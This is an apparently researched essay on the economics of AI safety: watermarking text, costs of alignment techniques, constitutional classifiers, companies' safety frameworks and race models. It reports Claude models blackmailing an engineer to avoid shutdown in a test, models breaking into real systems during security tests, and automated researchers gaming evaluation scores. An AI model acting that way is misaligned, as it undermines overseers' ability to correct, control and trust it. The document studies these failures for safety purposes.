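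The Gemini test doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to fear losing users. It measured whether people liked the answers, while OpenAI asked people in its survey whether a watermark would make them use a chatbot less. Someone who wants to pass off a chatbot's essay as their own could be happy with its quality and still stop using the chatbot because of the watermark.

### The cost of marking text alone

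In the adoption rule, the benefit b to a company that watermarks its text is close to zero or might even be negative, because most of the benefit goes to teachers, publishers and readers. The computing costs almost nothing, so the cost c comes mainly from losing customers, and how many leave depends on what competitors do.

If the 30% of users in OpenAI's survey really had cut their use by a third, ChatGPT would have lost a tenth of its use, much of it to competitors without watermarks. Those users would have had fewer alternatives if every chatbot had a watermark. People often say they will leave a product and then don't, so the real loss might have been much smaller, but OpenAI would have had to release the watermark to find out.

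The benefit to other people also depends on how many companies use watermarks. A teacher who can detect only ChatGPT's text will miss essays from other chatbots, and students who want to cheat will learn which ones to use. So the first company to adopt watermarks might lose customers without helping teachers much. A rule that binds all the companies helps with both problems, as a league rule did for hockey helmets.

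### The European and Californian rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted by the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2026). The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until December 2, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

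The Act doesn't specifically require a watermark. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in June, recognizes watermarking as one acceptable method and commits signatories to providing detection. About 190 organizations had signed by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, but following the code should make it easier to show compliance. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters discussed a minimum text length with the major companies and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

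California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, after legislators had postponed it from January. It requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free detection tool. The act covers images, video and audio but not text. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested 13 companies' tools that August and concluded that the tools needed work.

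### What companies did next

Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would watermark all their text, using a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic says it is doing this to comply with the AI Act (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). It applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit it by region, and users can't turn it off.

Many users complained angrily that the watermark would ruin code or secretly identify them, and the business press reported that some had canceled their subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) points out that Google already seemed to be doing something similar with Gemini.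 People apparently reacted more to the announcement than to any change in the text, which fits OpenAI's survey better than Google's thumbs-up ratings. Without figures on how many people canceled and whether they stayed away, we can't tell whether the commercial danger was large.

Some of the criticism was about honest users. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude can mark text it has only proofread, which the law exempts from marking. Anthropic replies that Claude chooses few of the words in a proofread text, so the watermark may be too weak to detect.

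OpenAI followed on October 5 with a watermark called textGrain. It said it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Software developers elsewhere who build on its models can choose to turn the watermark on. OpenAI said a regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The regional start also means that OpenAI doesn't watermark ChatGPT's text in most places where the law doesn't require it.

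With a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, OpenAI caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. At the same setting, the detection rates for the 60% watermark in the table above would be about 70% and 96%. Detection was much worse for mathematics, and editing a quarter of the words reduced it to 17%. Part of the weakness may be deliberate, since *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that textGrain balances the strength of the signal against randomness in the model's choices, which keeps answers from becoming repetitive.

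A 1% error rate is still high when the result is used to accuse someone. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of about 300 words each, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. The detector would catch about 95 of those and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about one in twelve of the accused students would be innocent. OpenAI cites errors like these as a reason to limit access to its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations.

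The EU AI Act has got companies to watermark text faster than it has let ordinary readers use the marks. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including many from before the August deadline. In six of them, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings. Anthropic's detector is open only to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists, schools and some businesses. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) quotes Aaronson as "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public.

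### What shared detection would need

A detector for Claude's watermark can't recognize ChatGPT's, because each company has its own key and often its own method. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine wrote a passage has to check with every company separately. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human writing, together they will wrongly flag 9.6% of it. To keep the total to 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1%. In the earlier example, a detector with that stricter limit would catch about 82% of 400-token watermarked passages instead of 96%.

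A study published by the European Commission (2026) uses "interoperability" to mean that one detection method could feasibly work across companies and technologies. A single service could pass each text to every company's detector and combine the results. The companies probably couldn't just publish their keys, because anyone with a key could add the watermark to human writing or remove it from a model's. Even a public detector that kept the key secret would let people keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the watermark. That is a reason to limit access, but a watermark that few people can check is much less useful.

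People would also need reason to trust the results. Nemecek and colleagues call for a shared testing method, disclosure of each watermark's settings, and samples from the same model with and without the mark. They also want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys. A company that gave every customer a different key could trace a text to the customer who generated it without adding anything to the text, and no outside test could rule this out. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify anyone, but users currently can't verify that.

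None of this would cover a downloaded model. The software that picks each token also adds the watermark, and anyone who runs the model themselves can change that software to leave the watermark out.

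## Alignment techniques that cost more to use

Many alignment techniques have less commercial appeal than RLHF, and their costs to developers vary widely. The cheapest require only different training data, others add computation to every conversation, and the most expensive would require companies to build AI systems in a new way.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

The pretraining data for language models includes a lot of text about AI, much of which describes AI going wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether this text makes models behave worse, and whether adding stories about well-behaved AI makes them behave better.

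The team, led by the research group Geodesic Research, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model got ordinary text, and another got the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the team added synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, that made up about 1% of the training text. In one set, AI systems misbehaved, and in the other, they considered misbehaving and chose not to.

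The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
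| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The team wrote no documents about the scenarios in the last column, so the fourth model can't simply have memorized the answers. It also kept its advantage after all the models had gone through the same chatbot training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, it chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one by then, so nobody fully understands how this works.

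A developer could apply the technique to a model it already has. When the team added the documents only in a final 1 billion tokens of training, the model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time after chatbot training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. That final stage lengthened training by less than 0.2%.

Scores on seven general tests fell slightly on average, from 49% to 45% with documents throughout and to 47% when they came late. The paper calls this minimal, but scores on some tests fell further. With documents throughout, the score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. With late documents, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 53% to 47%. Some of this could be chance, since each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for the team to repeat. A company that advertises its test scores would still want to know about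 these possible losses before adopting the technique.

A developer would also want to know how many more of these documents a larger model would need. If the proportions stayed the same, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 18 billion tokens of them added late in training, or 200 billion added throughout. If a fixed amount is enough, the extra training would be trivial for a large developer. It is also uncertain whether the behavioral results would hold at that scale, because the test models were small, chose between two written options, and never went through the reinforcement learning that companies use for reasoning models.

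### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic already uses a related technique in its products. In a 2025 test with a fictional scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the test the models used tools and acted on their own.

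The obvious first remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in situations much like the test. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model explaining its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

In the best dataset, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. This dataset worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, though it was one twenty-eighth the size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A model trained without that step misbehaved 19% of the time.

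In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues give no figure for lost capability, so the performance tax is unknown. Most of the visible tax is a development tax, since the final dataset is tiny but researchers had to try many others to find it. Other companies can now copy the methods without repeating that search, though some details may depend on how Anthropic trains its models.

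The same experiments also show an easy way to make a model look safe. Training on near-copies of the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A company under pressure to pass a well-known test could do this training and go no further.

### A safeguard that got much cheaper

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate programs that monitor conversations and block help with dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. They reduce misuse but don't change what the model is inclined to do. However, their running costs are unusually clear, and Anthropic has published how they changed.

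An early prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic described the extra computing it needed as "moderate", and the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at 23.7%. The later paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges more directly that the extra computing and the refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the 2025 version.

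Anthropic's next design was more accurate because it read each answer together with the question, but it took 50% more computing. If that means 50% more than the first version's classifiers, the overhead rose to about 36%. The company then stopped running the expensive check on everything. A very cheap check now screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger check. The overhead is roughly

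a + fb

where a is the cost of the cheap check, b is the cost of the strong one, and f is the share of exchanges that reach it. With a close to zero, b = 36% and f = 2.5%, the total is 0.9%.

Those inputs are only illustrative, but the result is close to what Anthropic reports. The new system adds about 1% to computing costs, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold saving over the design that checked everything. During a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 per million, compared with about 3,800 extra refusals per million under the first version.

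This is close to Gooen's idea of accepting a high alignment tax only on the few tasks that need it. He worried about how to identify those tasks beforehand. Here, a low-compute check identifies them by reusing calculations the model has already made. The check can be wrong fairly often because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Engineering cut the safeguard's cost, c, which made it easier to adopt without more pressure from customers or regulators. But the cheap check needs access to the model's internal calculations. A company that builds its product on somebody else's model usually lacks that access, so it would have to rely on the supplier or pay for a more expensive check.

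### Building a different kind of system

Better training data and classifiers fit into the way companies already work, much as a team can start writing its new code in Rust. Adopting some other proposals would be more like rewriting all the existing code. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses two of them.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories and estimate how likely each is given the evidence. Another would use the theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. People could use the system for research, or to check whether an action planned by an ordinary AI agent is dangerous. The researchers hope that a system without goals would have no reason to deceive anyone or seek power.

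Developers would have to train the full version from scratch by a new method. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. It also wouldn't carry out tasks by itself, which is much of what customers want from AI agents.

*Iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts with a person and some weak AI assistants. The person splits a hard task into easier pieces, the assistants do the pieces, and the person combines the results. Developers then train a new assistant to do directly what the whole group did. In the next round, the person works with copies of this better assistant on harder tasks. If all goes well, everything the AI learns comes from work that a person directed.

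This training method would require people to break up an enormous number of tasks, and Dung and Mai know of no leading AI system trained with it.

### Do the cheap techniques fail together?

Using several imperfect techniques at once is safer than using one, but only if they don't all fail in the same circumstances. Suppose a developer has three techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if half of each technique's failures come from one condition that occurs 5% of the time and defeats all three, they fail together slightly more than 5% of the time, and adding more techniques with the same weakness can't bring that rate below 5%. Adding one technique that works 90% of the time under that condition would cut the rate to about 0.5%.

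Dung and Mai rated seven techniques to see how much their weaknesses overlap. Besides RLHF, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, they considered:

- AI feedback, in which a model replaces some or all of the human raters
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the activity inside a model that goes with concepts such as honesty

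They asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. The first is that developers won't accept its alignment tax. The other six would cause trouble even if developers adopted the technique. AI might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. Models might learn early in training to fake good behavior, or collude with one another. Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave generally, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it. And models might draw the wrong lessons from alignment training and behave differently in new situations.

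The paper's summary table and its written explanations don't quite agree, so both counts appear here.

| Technique | Would its cost prevent adoption? | Other failures, summary table (of 6) | Other failures, written explanation (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | 5 | 5 |
| AI feedback | No | 6 | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | 6 | 6 |
| Representation engineering | No | 2 | 2 |
| Debate | Unclear | 5 | 5 |
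| Iterated amplification | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Scientist AI | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear | 1, with 1 unclear |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the six weaknesses. A developer that used only those three would therefore have much less protection than it would get from three techniques with different weaknesses. Competition could easily produce this outcome, because each company would adopt whatever cost it least, leaving them all with the same weaknesses.

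The ratings only modestly support the idea that a low alignment tax is the problem. Representation engineering also has a low tax, and adding it would leave only two weaknesses that all four techniques share: early deception and bad generalization from training. Dung and Mai call its tax moderate in their discussion but treat it as low in their ratings. The three techniques with the most overlap all train a finished base model on somebody's judgments, so it isn't surprising that they fail in similar ways.

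The good ratings of the expensive techniques deserve even more caution. People discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on models that had been through ordinary training, and nobody has a large Scientist AI to experiment on. The paper rates iterated amplification as avoiding that failure because it is supposed to work without pretraining, but a developer that started from a pretrained model to save money might bring the failure back. The paper also marks iterated amplification down for bad generalization because neural networks can generalize unexpectedly, yet it doesn't mark down Scientist AI, which would use them too.

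A bad rating means a technique's chance of failing is too large to ignore, not that it is certain to fail, so two techniques with the same weakness might still fail at different times. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and safety tests, some of which take few resources and might fail in other ways.

One later result does fit their ratings. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that its added documents didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, so this easy technique seems to share at least one weakness with RLHF. It is reasonable to worry that easy training methods have similar weaknesses, but the ratings don't establish that more demanding techniques would make up for them.

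### No technique is known to be enough

No current technique, cheap or expensive, is known to be sufficient to align much more capable AI systems. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods aren't sufficient on their own and that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

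Current models also still misbehave in ways that matter. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after a configuration mistake gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and a similar one at a British government institute partly to poor operational security. It also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

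Narrow fixes also remain a problem. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The success with ethical advice did carry over to quite different situations, but Lindsey's report suggests that such successes are hard to repeat reliably.

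Memory-safe languages and CFC substitutes existed, so people could ask why others weren't using them. For advanced AI, part of the question is whether companies would adopt a sufficient alignment technique if somebody found one. Shlegeris's guess about unused solutions concerned this part, since it assumed that researchers had more or less solved the problem in time. The other part is whether companies use the techniques that already reduce some harms. These techniques are incomplete, but they are known fixes that companies can leave unused today.

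### Can AI make alignment cheaper?

AI has made it much cheaper to rewrite old software in Rust, and is starting to do some alignment research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five copies of Claude spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. Each trial had about half an hour of training on one processor.

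The best method reduced every fault, including on a test the AI researchers hadn't seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For each of seven faults, the best AI method also beat the best idea from a group of 28 experienced human researchers. That comparison favors the AI, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas before submitting them, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

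Even so, the AI researchers were much cheaper. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. Five AI researchers working the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than one person working eight hours ($1,200). The $4 excludes the processors used for training and the work of building the tests.

This mainly reduces the development tax. The performance tax may be larger than it first appears. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), that Claude had found the fixes "without degrading capabilities". But scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten of the winning methods, and five of them fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the test had only 200 questions and could miss a loss of about 11 points. But if each score had been equally likely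 to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

In another test, on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on them scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If that result holds up outside the audit, a company could get much of the measurable benefit for very little money, and cost would be a weaker excuse for doing nothing.

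Both experiments depended on a test that could score each attempt. Nobody has a comparable test for faults that are unknown, rare, or visible only after days of work. Automated researchers can also exploit a test. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, which usually meant rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these became a winning method, but Claude wasn't trying very hard to avoid detection.

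The AI researchers also did not explore very widely. Of their methods for flattery, 98% trained the model on better answers that it had written itself. For power-seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, as RLHF does. When the team accepted only unusual ideas, the new best method did much better on a broad audit of power-seeking but worse on a broad audit of flattery. Without a requirement like that, cheap automated research may mostly produce more techniques of the kind Dung and Mai expect to fail together. Scientist AI would be much harder to develop this way, because it is a new kind of AI system and can't be trained from scratch in half an hour on one processor.

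## Safety promises among competing AI companies

A company can promise in advance to use safeguards that it might later be tempted to skip. Many leading AI developers have done this in a *safety framework*, a published policy on the safeguards the company will have in place at each level of model capability. Publishing a framework takes little effort, but keeping the promise could mean holding back a finished model while competitors sell theirs. In the adoption rule, c is high when n is low, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both account for this problem.

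Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025. Most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, though a few governments have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

### What OpenAI promises

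OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold for weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

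A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon. OpenAI hasn't worked out which safeguards would be enough for such a model, and it promises to stop developing any model that reaches the threshold until it has.

The framework also gives OpenAI a reason to work on alignment. Before OpenAI uses a model with High cyberattack ability widely within the company, it needs safeguards against the model causing severe harm on its own initiative. It could argue that the model reliably applies human values in unfamiliar situations, but it could instead argue that monitoring would catch any misbehavior or that the model lacks the access needed to do damage. If monitoring were cheaper, OpenAI could keep this promise without adopting a better alignment technique.

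OpenAI largely judges its own compliance. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI may lower its safeguards for one of these abilities if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the policy, summarizes this as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to that line.

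The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. If a careless company already sells a model that helps people build weapons, an attacker can use that model, so strict safeguards on ChatGPT prevent less harm than before. But a misaligned model can do harm regardless of what other companies have released. Suppose two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, for a total of about 2%. If one company lets its risk rise to 5%, the other's 1% still adds almost as much to the total as before. A company that weakened its safeguards against misalignment would therefore find it hard to argue that it hadn't raised the overall risk.

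The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival prevents one kind of downward spiral. If two companies have the same clause, only the one with stronger safeguards may weaken them, and it must stay above the other's level, so the two can't keep undercutting each other. But a third company with no such clause could drop its safeguards almost completely. The other two could then weaken theirs to just above that level, unless they judged that doing so would increase the overall risk.

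OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's early policy sounded firmer. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

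But the promise had an exception, which Anthropic later broadened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward imminent global catastrophe. From 2024 it could also do so if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case it would urge the US government to act.

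In February 2026, Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by the most capable governments, for example, is now mainly a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. A country that cuts its carbon emissions alone has a similar problem in that it does too little good, but Anthropic thinks that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME, more bluntly, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors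 are blazing ahead."

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post about the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. By the time laboratory trials finished, more powerful models were available. Governments were also moving slowly, and some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without their help.

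The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, because deciding that it had could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund count this as one justification for the change.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the pause with three conditional promises. In the first two rows of the table, a "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

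| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly nobody else is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
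| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promise in the second row creates a tipping point much like the one for DNSSEC. If every company made only that promise, they could keep it either all with strong safeguards or all with weak ones. One competitor that has weak safeguards, or won't reveal its safeguards, is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

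The third promise is the most useful for spreading cheap alignment techniques. If another company showed that adding a small amount of training data made its models behave much better, Anthropic would have to try to match the result. It wouldn't have to try to match a technique like Scientist AI unless somebody found a way to build it cheaply.

When readers of the new policy asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other situations, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could. By July, the company had added to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when none of these promises required a pause, which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

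### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first. A company that has promised to pause risks its reputation if it releases a dangerous model anyway, and an actual pause would show that it takes the danger seriously. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argue that if Anthropic thinks companies can't solve this problem individually, it should push harder for regulation.

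They came to see the change more favorably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They would rather it admit this than leave in place a promise it won't honor. Anthropic also now promises to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. But it still sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

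Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will instead release a model whenever it convinces itself that the benefits outweigh the risks. He adds that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Anthropic says the old promise led it to develop the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Other companies later built similar ones. Those safeguards turned out to be affordable, and Anthropic kept them, but it gave up the implied promise to pause without ever having had to keep it. This fits the adoption rule well, although one company's history can't establish a general pattern.

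The change to Anthropic's policy was larger than the exception in the old version makes it seem. Both versions let Anthropic respond to what competitors do, but the old one started from strong safeguards and allowed exceptions, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them in certain situations. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, so the starting point matters a lot.

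### A race that the careful team can lose

Anthropic's argument resembles a simple model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest

c − s

builds its AI first, so every bit of safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. (In this model, c is capability, not cost.)

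A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Or the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is worth about s − D. The follower races if

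s − D > (1 − e)s

or, rearranging, if s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety no higher than D/e without provoking the follower. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most s = 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to race, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader tried s = 0.5, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.25 from holding back and almost 0.4 from racing. With enmity of 1, the leader can sustain only s = 0.1. With enmity of 0.1 or less, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

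These numbers depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the first team to finish takes everything, and only its safety matters. No customer prefers a safer product, no law punishes a careless team, and the teams can't make a binding agreement. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it is creating. Real developers disagree about that, and a team that underestimates the danger will race when, according to the model, it should hold back.

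The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit, which is a very high alignment tax. If it instead reduces speed by k units, the team with the highest c − ks wins, and the same steps give a maximum safety of D/(ke). With D = 0.1 and e = 0.5, reducing k from 1 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.8, and reducing it to 0.2 makes complete safety possible. Lowering the alignment tax can therefore help a lot even if companies remain just as hostile to one another. If the tax were negative, safety would speed a team up, so teams would have a competitive incentive to invest in it.

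### When more teams make the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually but not always increase the danger. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

| μ | Two teams | Five teams |
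|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

When skill matters a lot, only weak teams take big risks. With five teams, the winner is very unlikely to be weak, so extra competition makes a disaster less likely.

This result probably doesn't apply well to today's AI companies, because they know a lot about one another's AI systems. In the model, extra teams always increase the danger if all teams know one another's capabilities.

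Knowing more about capabilities can itself also raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, even its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. This complicates promises like Anthropic's, which require the company to know whether it has a lead. But two of its three promises depend on knowing about competitors' *safeguards*, and the model doesn't cover the effects of revealing those.

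### How much of the race is about winning?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner takes everything. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows for contests in which the winner takes less than that, and tries to identify which motives make companies hurry.

Three companies are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each uses 5% of its computing for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous models arrive. A catastrophe at any company would wipe out all three. But a company that reaches AI surpassing human scientists a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the main commercial prize.

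Gan measures danger by a cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A company that arrives a month sooner raises its expected payoff by about 0.25% because it gets the money earlier, and by another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. It ignores the losses that a catastrophe would cause the other two, so it counts only a third of the harm. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces H by at least

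3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

If one rule set the same pace for everyone, no company could improve its odds by hurrying, and the rule would take all three companies' losses into account. A month's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced H by just 0.25%. The gap between these thresholds makes an enormous difference in the model:

| | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
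|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They count everyone's losses but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| They ignore others' losses but get no prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

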